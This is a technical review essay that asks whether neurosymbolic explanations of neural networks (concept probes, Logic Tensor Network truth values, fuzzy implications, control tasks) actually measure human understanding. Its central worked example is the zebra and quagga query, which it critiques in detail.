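# Do neurosymbolic explanations work? Reported relevance and measured human understanding

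## What neurosymbolic explanations are and what they promise

A neurosymbolic explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in symbols with defined meanings, such as named concepts, rules, or logical formulas. It comes from neurosymbolic AI, a field that combines two older traditions, symbolic AI and neural networks. Early AI programs were largely symbolic. MYCIN, a medical expert system, applied explicit rules and could list the ones that led to a diagnosis. Neural networks learn from examples instead. They handle photographs, speech and ordinary text far better, but what they have learned is stored in millions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for an output by reading them. Neurosymbolic explanation is an attempt to provide a list of rules for neural networks like the one MYCIN could give.

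Papers in the field usually support an explanation with a score computed from the model, such as how often a rule agrees with the network. Many then conclude that people can understand and correct the system. The score doesn't measure whether people can do either, so this conclusion needs evidence linking the two.

### The vocabulary

A *neural network* is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The phone software that names the animal in a photograph is a neural network.

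A *concept* is a property or kind of thing that people have a word for, such as being striped. A *predicate* turns the concept into a symbol that applies to an item. For example, stripe(x) is true of a zebra crossing and false of a blank wall. Many neurosymbolic systems let a predicate be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so a worn crossing might get 0.6. A symbol's *grounding* is the computation in the network that gives the symbol its value.

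A *rule* joins predicates into a condition and a result. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, offer a toy example: if a person is over 60 and smokes, then the risk is high. A *first-order formula* can also cover relations between things, and can range over all of them ("for all", written ∀) or claim that at least one exists (∃). The example that d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, uses is one that children learn from toy blocks. If one tower is taller than another, and that other is taller than yet another, then the first is taller than the last:

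∀X,Y,Z: (GreaterThan(X,Y) ∧ GreaterThan(Y,Z)) → GreaterThan(X,Z)

Researchers differ on which borderline methods count as neurosymbolic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, require a method to have an explicit symbolic representation with defined semantics that is used directly in training or inference. This definition excludes a chatbot that writes out its reasoning in English. Read strictly, it also excludes a list of rules that a researcher extracts from a trained network and never feeds back into it. Stan and colleagues include such lists. Their wider usage suits questions about explanation better, because rules and decision trees are the most common explanations in the studies they reviewed.

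### Where the symbols enter, and what a reader sees

*Extraction* takes place after training. An algorithm leaves the network unchanged and fits a surrogate, a simple set of rules or a decision tree that imitates the network's outputs. The surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the network. A reader gets if-then rules or a path through a tree, such as "if cholesterol is above 240 and blood pressure is above 140, then risk is high." Different procedures can produce the same answers, so high fidelity does not show that the network uses cholesterol.

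*Injection* takes place during training. Someone writes down a condition in advance, for instance that every pregnant patient with diabetes counts as high risk. In the standard form that Stan and colleagues give, training then minimises a sum:

L(θ) + λ · L_sym(θ; C)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for its ordinary prediction error, C for the set of conditions, L_sym for how badly the network violates them, and λ for how heavily violations are penalized. A larger λ makes the network follow the conditions more closely, but it can reduce accuracy if the conditions are incomplete or wrong. The reader gets a report of which conditions the model satisfies. That report is limited because a penalty lets the network trade violations against prediction error. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a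 penalty does not guarantee that the conditions will hold for the next input. Some designs build the conditions into the architecture, which can provide a guarantee. A predictor trained with only a penalty may be an ordinary network with no symbols to inspect.

A *hybrid* keeps the symbols in the running system. Typically, a neural part turns the raw input into symbols, a symbolic part reasons with them, and the reader gets the trace of that reasoning. In a toy symptom checker from the same review, the score starts at 0, fever adds 2, cough adds 1, and a total of 2 or more gives a positive result. A reader can follow the steps and see that fever alone is enough for a positive result. Hybrids account for 123 of the 273 studies, extraction for 79 and injection for 71.

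Real projects mix these designs. Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, start from a trained image classifier. They train small classifiers called concept probes on its internal activations, one for each concept that a user has chosen and illustrated with pictures. Each probe becomes a predicate. The user then queries the network with formulas about these predicates and receives a truth value for each, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the formula holds on a set of data. In their demonstration, Wagner and Garcez ask what makes the network label a picture a zebra. If the user dislikes the result, they add a new formula to the next round of training. D'Avila Garcez calls the general pattern the neurosymbolic cycle and sums it up as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat": extract symbols from a partly trained network, reason about them, put the result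 back, and train further.

### The case for symbols

Wagner and Garcez want to use logic as a common language between people and the representations inside a model. They consider natural language too ambiguous for this, including text from a large language model. A formula has a fixed meaning, so two people can run the same query on two networks and compare the results. Users can also combine formulas, so someone with one probe for stripes and another for the horse family can query for things that are both striped and horse-like without collecting pictures for a third probe.

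Symbols also let a domain expert check what a network has learned. Suppose extraction yields A → B, meaning that whenever one group of neurons is active, so is another. D'Avila Garcez lists questions the expert can then ask. What if B were false? What is the smallest change to A that would push the probability of B below 0.5? Does B occur only when A does? The expert can also edit the description. Wagner and Garcez complain that most explanation methods expose a fault but leave the user no remedy except to collect more data and retrain, whereas a formula can itself become a training constraint. A good rule may also apply in other domains. The rule about taller towers holds for larger numbers too, so a system that has learned it from blocks should need less data for digits.

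A first-order rule applies to any object, even though the network behind it saw only finitely many, and d'Avila Garcez holds that chains of such rules avoid the build-up of errors that affects long numerical computations. But he adds that the symbols describe the network only "up to fidelity error". This condition weakens his argument more than he allows, because valid logic adds no errors to a derivation but cannot remove those already in the rules. Suppose the rules that penguins are birds and that birds fly each match a network's outputs on nearly every photograph in a collection. It follows validly that penguins fly, but that conclusion may not match the network's output for any penguin.

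Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make a similar recommendation based on what users need in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They leave open whether an AI system needs symbols for its own reasoning, but argue that people need them because the alternatives are worse. People could learn to read the machine's internal representations, which they dismiss as a poor way to design our own future. Or both sides could exchange raw material such as images, highlighted regions and video clips, which would put an intolerable cognitive load on the human once tasks grow complex. They therefore recommend a symbolic interface, whatever the system uses internally, so that it can explain itself and take advice in the user's vocabulary.

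One of their case studies shows how this might work. A user asks why the system chose its plan over the one the user expected. The system samples its own opaque decision model and uses the samples to learn a small symbolic model of preconditions and costs, expressed in concepts the user supplied. It answers from that model. If it can't find an answer in those concepts, it flags the vocabulary as possibly incomplete. It also tracks the accuracy of its concept classifiers, because a learned grounding is, in the paper's words, "noisy at best".

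The two papers disagree about what the common language should be. Kambhampati and colleagues insist on symbols that already mean something to the people involved. Wagner and Garcez go further and ask for first-order logic, a notation that most doctors and loan officers have never used. They concede that logic may be a barrier and suggest software that helps users write queries. Experimenters can measure cognitive load, but the 2021 paper, a programmatic essay, makes its claim about it without an experiment. Named concepts may reduce the load, and quantified formulas may then increase it again.

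### What symbolic form leaves open

Some writers assume that a symbolic format guarantees readability. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026), for example, describes representations in a symbolic system as "human-understandable by construction". Stan and colleagues disagree. They argue that whether people can follow a set of rules depends on its length, its logical form, and how its author names and groups the parts. A rule with forty conditions is as symbolic as a rule with two, but it is likely to be harder to follow.

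Even a short and well-named trace covers only part of the system. Marra and colleagues call hybrids interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning stays simple enough and both parts attach the same meaning to the symbols. But they add that the trace is faithful to the symbolic computation and does not explain how the neural part produced its symbols. (An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the output and also describes the process that produced it.) Suppose the neural part of the symptom checker reads doctors' notes and outputs "fever" whenever a note comes from one particular ward. The trace would still run accurately from fever to a score of 2 to a positive result, but it would not show the reader that "fever" was based on the ward.

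Concept probes have a related weakness. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, observe that a probe can show that a layer contains information without showing how the network uses it. A network might encode stripes but classify an animal by the outline of its ears.

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a rough idea of how common the difficulty is. They sorted 191 studies by whether a person can read what passes between the neural and symbolic parts and whether a person can follow the decision. Both were largely hidden in 74 studies and partly readable in 110, and the remaining seven fell into the three better classes. They write that the gains in explainability are "less evident than imagined". They judged each design themselves and did not test readers, so the sorting is evidence about architecture and only indirectly about comprehension.

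### Three things called alignment

Both sides of this debate use the word "alignment", and they use it for at least three different achievements.

The weakest sense in which a model can be aligned, and the easiest to check, is that it satisfies a stated constraint. Marra and colleagues describe a network that sees three handwritten digits and learns only from the requirement that the first two add up to the third. It can meet this requirement by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

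In another sense, a person and a model are aligned if they mean the same thing by a symbol. The all-zero network is not aligned in this sense, and neither is a car described in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025). The car's rule is to stop for pedestrians or red lights, and its red-light symbol has come to respond to pedestrians too. The car stops when it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light as the reason.

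The sense that matters most to the public is that the system does what the person intends, and shared symbols don't guarantee this either. One fairness constraint that Wagner and Garcez discuss requires the model to predict the same average rate of credit default for women and men in matching risk classes. Even if everyone agrees on what "woman", "man" and "default" mean, a model can satisfy this constraint while giving two nearly identical applicants opposite predictions, because these cancel out in the average. That model would not do what a person intends if they want similar applicants treated alike. Wagner and Garcez say that fairness and explanation together fall short of value alignment, and they leave privacy, autonomy and the avoidance of harm to future work.

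### From reported relevance to measured understanding

There are two kinds of claims that an explanation is good. *Reported relevance* is any score or statement that a method's authors offer, without testing readers, to show that an explanation captures what matters in the model. *Measured understanding* is how well people perform on tasks that require knowing how the system behaves, compared with people who lack the explanation. For example, a researcher might give the symptom checker's rules to half of a group of nurses, then ask all of them to predict the checker's output for twenty new patients.

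Wagner and Garcez give a clear example of reported relevance. They grant that queries in logic are hard to write, but say that readers should accept first-order logic as "a relevant approximation of the processes at play". They support this with truth values from the trained network. No reader had to predict or judge anything, so we don't know how close the approximation is or for whom it is relevant. A newer paper, *NEURON* (2026), presents a system for clinical explanations and uses a language model to rate whether an explanation would help users to understand, anticipate or act on predictions. This resembles a user study, but the score comes from one language model and not from users, so it is also reported relevance.

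For a claim that a neurosymbolic explanation works, five things have to hold together. With the symptom checker as the example:

1. The symbol tracks its concept. "Fever" takes a high value for patients with a fever, and not for everyone on one ward.
2. The formula's score reflects the model. A truth value of 0.95 for "patients with fever are positive" comes from what the network computes, and would not collapse under another reasonable way of scoring the formula.
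3. The rule holds beyond the sample. Wagner and Garcez note that "for all x" in their system covers the available examples, while the same words in logic cover a possibly infinite set. Next winter's patients belong only to the larger set.
4. The reader understands it. A nurse who has seen the rule predicts the system's output for a new patient better than a colleague who has not.
5. The reader acts better because of it. She overrules the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, or she writes a correction that changes what she meant to change. A nurse can pass the prediction test and still defer to every mistake.

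## Querying a trained network in logic, and what the truth value measures

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* uses a zebra example to demonstrate one full cycle of symbolic querying, from concept probes to retraining. The evidence at almost every step is a truth value, so the strength of the demonstration depends on what a truth value measures.

### The zebra and the quagga

The network is GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of its outputs is a number between 0 and 1 for the class zebra. Wagner and Garcez wanted to describe this class with four concepts: stripes, dots, zigzags, and equids (the horse family, including donkeys and zebras). For each concept they took 150 example pictures from Broden, a dataset that pairs images with visual concepts, and 150 counterexamples.

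Wagner and Garcez then trained a linear probe for each concept. When a picture passes through the network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the activations of that layer's neurons. They chose one layer, generally the last before the final classification, and recorded its activations for the concept's examples and counterexamples. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training sets the weights so that the total separates the examples from the counterexamples. The stripe probe's total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the value of stripe(x). The probe only reads the activations, so adding it doesn't change how the network behaves.

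The technique comes from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. TCAV uses the probe's weights to define a direction in the space of activations, called the *concept activation vector*, which points from pictures without the concept towards pictures with it. Kim and colleagues then calculate how much the network's score for a class would change if the activations moved a small step in that direction, which they call the conceptual sensitivity of the class. Wagner and Garcez keep the probe, drop the sensitivity calculation, and gain the ability to combine concepts in formulas.

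The formulas go into a Logic Tensor Network (LTN), a framework that turns logic into arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. In one query, they put the class on the left and a concept on the right:

∀x: zebra(x) → stripe(x)

They say that the truth value gives an insight into how important stripes are for the zebra output. Another query combines two concepts:

∀x: (equid(x) ∧ stripe(x)) → zebra(x)

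The rule that every striped horse-like animal is a zebra has a truth value of 0.98 on 3,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers conclude that the network classifies any striped horse-like object as a zebra.

They next tried a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, which was new to the network. The probes detected both a member of the horse family and stripes, and the network labelled it a zebra. Zoologists wouldn't necessarily object, since they class the quagga as a kind of zebra, but Wagner and Garcez suppose that a user wants the two kept apart. They introduce two more probes, bw(x) for black-and-white objects and col(x) for colourful ones, and make them mutually exclusive. Then they add a rule to the next round of training:

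∀x: (equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x)) → ¬zebra(x)

In words, a striped horse-like animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra. The rule's truth value rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations, and zebra(x) for the quagga fell to 0.08. The value of equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) for the quagga was still 0.97, which is reassuring because retraining could also have satisfied the rule by changing the network until the probes no longer detected a striped horse-like animal. The same rule appears in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021), several years before the article.

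Wagner and Garcez report no tests with readers. They also don't report the accuracy of the probes, the content of the 3,000 pictures, the data used in the five retraining iterations, or whether that data included the quagga picture. If it did, the 0.08 shows that the network fitted that one picture, and we don't know what it would do with another. They give no results after retraining for ordinary zebras or other classes, which matter because a network that stopped labelling anything as a zebra would satisfy the new rule perfectly. GoogLeNet's class outputs add up to 1, so other classes, which they don't name, must have gained what zebra lost on the quagga picture.

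### From a formula to a number

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, set out the arithmetic. If a and b are two truth values, then in their standard configuration:

- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is ab
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab

The last of these is the Reichenbach implication, which may be easier to read as 1 − a(1 − b). A picture counts against a rule only to the extent that the condition holds (a is high) and the result fails (b is low). If a and b are exactly 0 or 1, all four agree with ordinary logic.

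In the quagga example, the condition "equid and stripe" has a value of 0.97 after retraining, and zebra has 0.08. With these operators, the original rule that striped horse-like animals are zebras gets a truth value of 1 − 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.08, or about 0.11, on this picture. The network no longer follows the old rule on the quagga, as the imagined user wanted.

"For all" has to combine the values from many pictures, v₁ to vₙ, into one. The formula is a generalised mean of the errors:

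1 − ( (1/n) · Σ (1 − vᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

The formula raises each picture's error, 1 − v, to the power p, averages the results over all n pictures, takes the p-th root, and subtracts that from 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average of the truth values. A larger p gives more weight to the pictures on which the rule does worst, and as p grows the result approaches the lowest truth value. Only that limit resembles "for all" in ordinary logic, where one counterexample makes the statement false.

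Badreddine and colleagues write that a formula with a low p in effect denotes that something holds for *some* x, and that with a higher p it may denote *most* x. They generally train with p = 2, because training that concentrates on outliers tends to get stuck. In one example, they query the trained network with p = 5 to interpret statements more strictly. The same formula can therefore have different truth values as a training target and as an explanation.

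A truth value also mixes how often a rule holds with how strongly it holds. At p = 1, a score of 0.98 could come from 3,000 pictures that all have the value 0.98, or from 2,940 pictures with a value of 1 and 60 with a value of 0. At p = 5, the first case still scores 0.98, but the second scores 0.54. Badreddine and colleagues make a related point about accuracy. A classifier that outputs 0.7 for every positive example can classify them all correctly, but the formula "every positive example is positive" would score only 0.7.

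LTN users can change the operators as well as p. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) formalises only one commonly used configuration of LTN, because a definition covering all configurations would be too abstract to be informative. In *sLTN* (2026), a variant of LTN, a settings object still assigns a separate operator to every connective and quantifier. *logLTN* (2023) uses a different "for all", which multiplies the values together, so a rule that scores 0.98 on each of 3,000 pictures has an overall truth value below 10⁻²⁶. The method works with the logarithm of this value, −60.6, which is easier to handle. Under the generalised mean, the same 3,000 values give 0.98 for any p.

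Wagner and Garcez refer readers to the LTN paper for these definitions. They say they use a generalised mean but don't give p.

### A high score for a rule that always fails

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Someone queries a network with the rule that every striped horse-like animal is a zebra, using 3,000 pictures. Only 60 pictures fit the condition of being striped and horse-like, with a value of 0.9. The network's zebra output for these is 0.1, so it contradicts the rule on all 60. The other 2,940 pictures show things like buses and teapots, for which the condition has a value of 0.02 and the zebra output is 0.

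On each of the 60 relevant pictures, the implication is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. On each of the others, it is 1 − 0.02 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. The formula for "for all" then gives:

| Pictures | p | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 1 | 0.96 |
| All 3,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| All 3,000 | 5 | 0.63 |
| All 3,000 | 6 | 0.58 |
| The 60 that fit the condition | any | 0.19 |

At p = 1, a rule that the network breaks at every opportunity gets a truth value of 0.96. A reader who saw only that number would probably conclude that the network follows the rule.

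The teapots raise the score because of *vacuous truth*. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "Every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room with no unicorns. This convention is harmless in a proof, but when truth values are averaged over pictures, every picture the rule doesn't apply to counts as a success.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, use the rule that all ravens are black to illustrate the problem. Suppose one system has observed a thousand black ravens, and another has observed a thousand things that are neither black nor ravens. Each has also observed one raven that isn't black. The rule has the same truth value for both systems, even though the only raven the second one observed wasn't black. The paper connects this to Hempel's raven paradox, a puzzle about whether a white shoe is evidence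 that ravens are black.

Switching to another implication wouldn't solve the problem. By definition, every fuzzy implication has the value 1 both when the condition and the result are fully true and when both are fully false, so a black raven and a white shoe always count the same. For values in between, though, the choice can change the score enormously. Van Krieken and colleagues list five common implications. In the invented example, with p = 1, they give:

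| Implication | "If a then b" | Each of the 60 | Each of the 2,940 | All 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Kleene-Dienes | the larger of 1 − a and b | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b, at most 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.11 | 0 | 0.002 |

The Gödel and Goguen scores are close to 0 because, on a picture of a teapot, the condition (0.02) is slightly higher than the result (0). If the network's zebra output for teapots were 0.02 instead of 0, both scores would rise to 0.98. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) similarly criticizes Gödel's versions of "and" and "or" as brittle because they make very binary choices. A reader couldn't learn from any of the five scores for the full set that there were 60 relevant pictures and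 that the network got them all wrong.

### Which pictures gave 0.98 and 0.09?

The published 0.98 could mean very different things depending on which 3,000 pictures were used. If they were drawn evenly from the thousand classes in the standard version of ImageNet, about three would show zebras. Even a network that never labelled anything as a zebra would then score about 0.999 at p = 1, 0.97 at p = 2, and 0.75 at p = 5.

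Suppose instead that nearly all the pictures showed ordinary zebras that the network labelled correctly. The rule's conclusion would then be true for almost every picture, and 1 − a + ab is 1 whenever b is 1, whatever the condition is. The rule that every dotted horse-like animal is a zebra would therefore score just as well.

Wagner and Garcez conclude that the network classifies *any* striped horse-like object as a zebra. To test this, they would need striped horse-like objects that aren't ordinary zebras, such as quaggas, crosses between zebras and donkeys, or horses in striped blankets. The 0.98 supports their conclusion only if the 3,000 pictures included a good number of these. The network did label a quagga as a zebra, which is a useful observation but covers only one picture.

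The 0.09 is harder to explain. The new rule applies only to striped horse-like animals that aren't black and white, which are rare in ordinary photo collections. If the bw probe works, ordinary zebras don't meet the condition. The rule should therefore have been vacuously true for nearly every picture, with an average close to 1.

The LTN formula shows that the calculation must have been unusual. A truth value of 0.09 means an aggregated error of 0.91. No picture can have an error above 1, so if the pictures that don't fit the condition have errors near 0, the share of relevant pictures must be at least 0.91^p. That minimum is 91% at p = 1, 83% at p = 2, and 62% at p = 5, even if the network completely contradicts the rule on every relevant picture. If only 60 of 3,000 pictures were relevant, p would have to be above 41, far higher than the values in the LTN paper.

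So an average over mostly irrelevant pictures cannot have produced the 0.09. Most likely, Wagner and Garcez evaluated this rule on a much narrower set, perhaps on the quagga alone. The figures after retraining fit this explanation. With zebra at 0.08, the new rule's value on the quagga must lie between 0.92 and 1 under the Reichenbach implication, and the reported value is 0.94. Querying a single picture or a small set is legitimate, but if they did so here and used a broad collection for the 0.98, the two numbers measure different things. The 0.98 might be high because of vacuous truth, which would hardly affect the 0.09.

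In an end note on "for all", Wagner and Garcez conjecture that only reasoning in first-order logic can extrapolate beyond what a network can generalise to. But a query checks its rules only on a sample, and van Krieken and colleagues note that replacing "all objects" with a sample makes the logic unsound, meaning that valid reasoning from true premises no longer guarantees a true conclusion.

### Occurring together and relying on

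Even if we knew the pictures and every setting, a high truth value for zebra(x) → stripe(x) would not show how important stripes are to the network's zebra output. For each picture, the calculation uses only two numbers, the zebra output and the stripe probe's output, so it includes no information about how the network arrived at "zebra".

A network can encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras, and a formula that combines probes doesn't show whether the network uses them. Suppose one network recognises zebras by their stripes and another by their manes, but their outputs and probe values are identical on every picture. Every formula about zebras and stripes then has the same truth value for both. Deleting the stripe activations would distinguish the two, because only the network that relies on stripes would stop recognising zebras.

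The truth value can even be highest for a concept that explains nothing. If a probe for "is a photograph" has a value of 1 for every picture in the set, the formula zebra(x) → photograph(x) has a truth value of 1 − a + a = 1. The same formula with stripes would have a lower truth value, because some zebras are partly hidden by grass or stand in the dark. A user who ranked concepts by truth value would conclude that being a photograph matters more to the zebra class than stripes do. Reversing the formula doesn't fix this. The rule stripe(x) → zebra(x) would have a low truth value for a network that relies heavily on stripes but also checks for a horse-like shape, because the network wouldn't label tigers and striped deckchairs as zebras.

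The sensitivity calculation in TCAV comes closer to what Wagner and Garcez want to know. It estimates how the zebra score would change if the activations contained a little more "stripe", so it would distinguish the network that uses stripes from the one that uses manes. But it covers only small changes. A more direct test would be to remove the stripe direction from the activations, or paint over the stripes in the pictures, and see how often the network still outputs "zebra". The retraining experiment shows that a rule can change how the network classifies a brown striped animal, but it doesn't show which features the network was using before.

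Knowing what occurs together can still be useful. If zebra(x) → stripe(x) has a low value among the pictures that a network labels as zebras, the network is labelling things without visible stripes as zebras, and a user can inspect those pictures. The individual pictures with low values are more informative for this purpose than the overall score.

### The case for fuzzy truth values

A much simpler alternative would be to count the pictures that fit the condition and report how many of them the network labelled as zebras. A count is unsuited to training because a network learns by gradient descent, in which an algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter a score and then adjusts the weights to improve it. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves a count unchanged, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Fuzzy truth values change smoothly, which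 allows a formula to serve as a training target.

Van Krieken and colleagues show that the approach can work. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images, and added rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". Without the rules, the network got 95.0% of the test images right. With them, it got 96.9% under the Reichenbach implication and 97.0% under Łukasiewicz. The choice of operator mattered here too, as adding the rules lowered accuracy to 94.0% under Goguen and 90.6% under Gödel.

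They also found that training doesn't always improve a rule's score as its author intends. Training can make "if a then b" truer by raising b or by lowering a. Under the Reichenbach implication, the upward adjustment to b is proportional to a, and the downward adjustment to a is proportional to 1 − b. In their example, a system starts with 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black. Training on "all ravens are black" could end at 0.3 for raven and 1 for black, which satisfies the rule but halves the score for raven. In the digit experiment, only 8% of the total adjustment under this implication went into raising results, and the other 92% went into lowering conditions. Most of these adjustments were correct, since most pairs of images don't show two zeros. But a person who adds a rule about quaggas can't assume that a higher truth value means the intended change took place. Wagner and Garcez were therefore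 right to check that the horse-family and stripe concepts survived retraining, and results for ordinary zebras would have been useful too.

A defender of the method can also answer the problem of vacuous truth, because LTN lets a user restrict a query to the relevant items. Badreddine and colleagues call this a guarded quantifier and illustrate it with three items. The condition is false for the first and true for the other two, and the results have values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. Written as an implication and averaged over all three items, the rule scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.83. If the query covers only the two items that meet the condition, the rule scores (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75. Restricting the query in the invented zebra example lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.19.

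A guarded query either includes an item or excludes it, so the user needs a threshold for the probe's output. In the invented example, any threshold between 0.02 and 0.9 selects the 60 relevant pictures, but with real probes many pictures would lie near the threshold. If no item meets the condition, LTN returns 1 for "for all", so a query about quaggas in a collection without quaggas would get a perfect score.

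Researchers who explain a network don't have to report the same number that they used for training. For a query like the zebra rule, they could state the operators and p, the source of the pictures, the threshold, how many pictures met the condition, and the truth value on those pictures alone. The invented example would then read, "60 of 3,000 pictures met the condition at a threshold of 0.5, and the truth value on them was 0.19," and readers would not mistake it for a rule that the network follows.

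A comparison score would also help, and one way to get it is to shuffle the condition's values randomly among the pictures and recompute the truth value. If the pictures are half zebras and half plain horses, a network that follows the rule should score close to 1 at p = 1, and shuffling should lower that to about 0.75. If the pictures are mostly teapots, shuffling will change almost nothing, which shows that the original score was little evidence that the network follows the rule. Badreddine and colleagues use another check in an example with blue and orange crabs. They query one rule that should hold (no blue crab is orange) and two that should fail (every blue crab is orange, and every blue crab is male). During training, the truth value of the first rule rose and the values of the other two fell.

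Measuring the effect of retraining requires the same figures from before and after, calculated on pictures not used in the retraining. For the quagga, these would include the network's results on several brown striped animals, the truth value of "every black-and-white striped equid is a zebra", and the network's accuracy on its other classes. Wagner and Garcez could have calculated most of these with the tools they already had. But all of these figures, like the original truth values, depend on the assumption that the stripe probe detects stripes.

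## Whether a symbol means what its name says

The person who collects a probe's example pictures also names the probe. If the striped examples were mostly fabrics and the counterexamples mostly landscapes, a probe that detected cloth would separate them as well as one that detected stripes, and its output would still appear in formulas as stripe(x). In hybrid systems, the connection between a symbol and its name can be even looser, because the network often learns symbols without labelled examples, using only the final answers and the rules in which the symbols appear.

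### What a probe's accuracy shows

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a layer's activations keep all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples. A high score may then reflect what the probe learned from its examples rather than what the network had computed.

Their check is the *control task*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word has. They then gave every distinct word a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probes again. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

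| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with the large hidden layer can memorise random tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify each word.

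Wagner and Garcez use linear probes, which is a point in their favour, but even a linear probe can memorise if it has few examples. Each of their probes learned from 300 pictures, and the layer of GoogLeNet just before the classifier has 1,024 activations. With more activations than pictures, a linear probe can separate almost any 150 of the pictures from the other 150, so only its accuracy on new pictures would be informative. A control task could help to interpret that accuracy. For example, it could give each kind of object in the collection a random label, such as "yes" for curtains and buses and "no" for teapots and horses. If a probe learned these labels and got new pictures right, the stripe probe might also have succeeded by learning which objects tend to appear in the striped set.

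Researchers still use control tasks in much the same form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without detecting its role in the sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different problem. Its probes use a language model's internal states at points along a chain of reasoning to predict whether patching with a given state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing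 scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting method that got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks that the network's representation contributes nothing when the labels are random.

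### Testing whether the network uses a concept

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Even so, the network may never use the property. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by changing the concept, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the output changes.

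One way is to edit the activations. If a is the list of activations for a picture and v is the stripe direction, scaled to length 1, then

a′ = a − (a · v)v

is the same list with its stripe component removed. The researcher passes a′ through the rest of the network and counts how many zebra pictures get a different label. She then repeats this with random directions for comparison. If removing stripes changes 70 labels in 100 and removing a random direction changes 2, the network relies on something in the stripe direction.

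If removing a direction labelled "stripes" from a network's activations changes its output, stripes may not be the cause, because if the direction also carries information about horse-like shapes, the edit removes some of that too. A small effect is also ambiguous, since the network might hold the same information in other directions. Large edits can produce activations that no real picture would cause. Editing the picture instead avoids this last problem if the result looks natural, but painting over a zebra's stripes also changes its contrast and colour. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

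### How stable a concept vector is

An explanation of a network is hard to judge when nobody knows what the network uses. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues therefore built Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which they control how colours, shapes and textures appear together (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024). In one version, every red shape was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, among other classes, and calculated TCAV scores, which measure how often a small step towards a concept raises a class's score.

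Red got a high score for the class of striped triangles, though colour isn't part of that class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't need red. Red and triangle were correlated in the training images, which made their vectors similar and gave red its high score. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, red didn't get a high score. Nicolson and colleagues call this overlap between vectors *entanglement*. Their red vector also partly encoded "not blue" and "not green", since no shape could have two colours.

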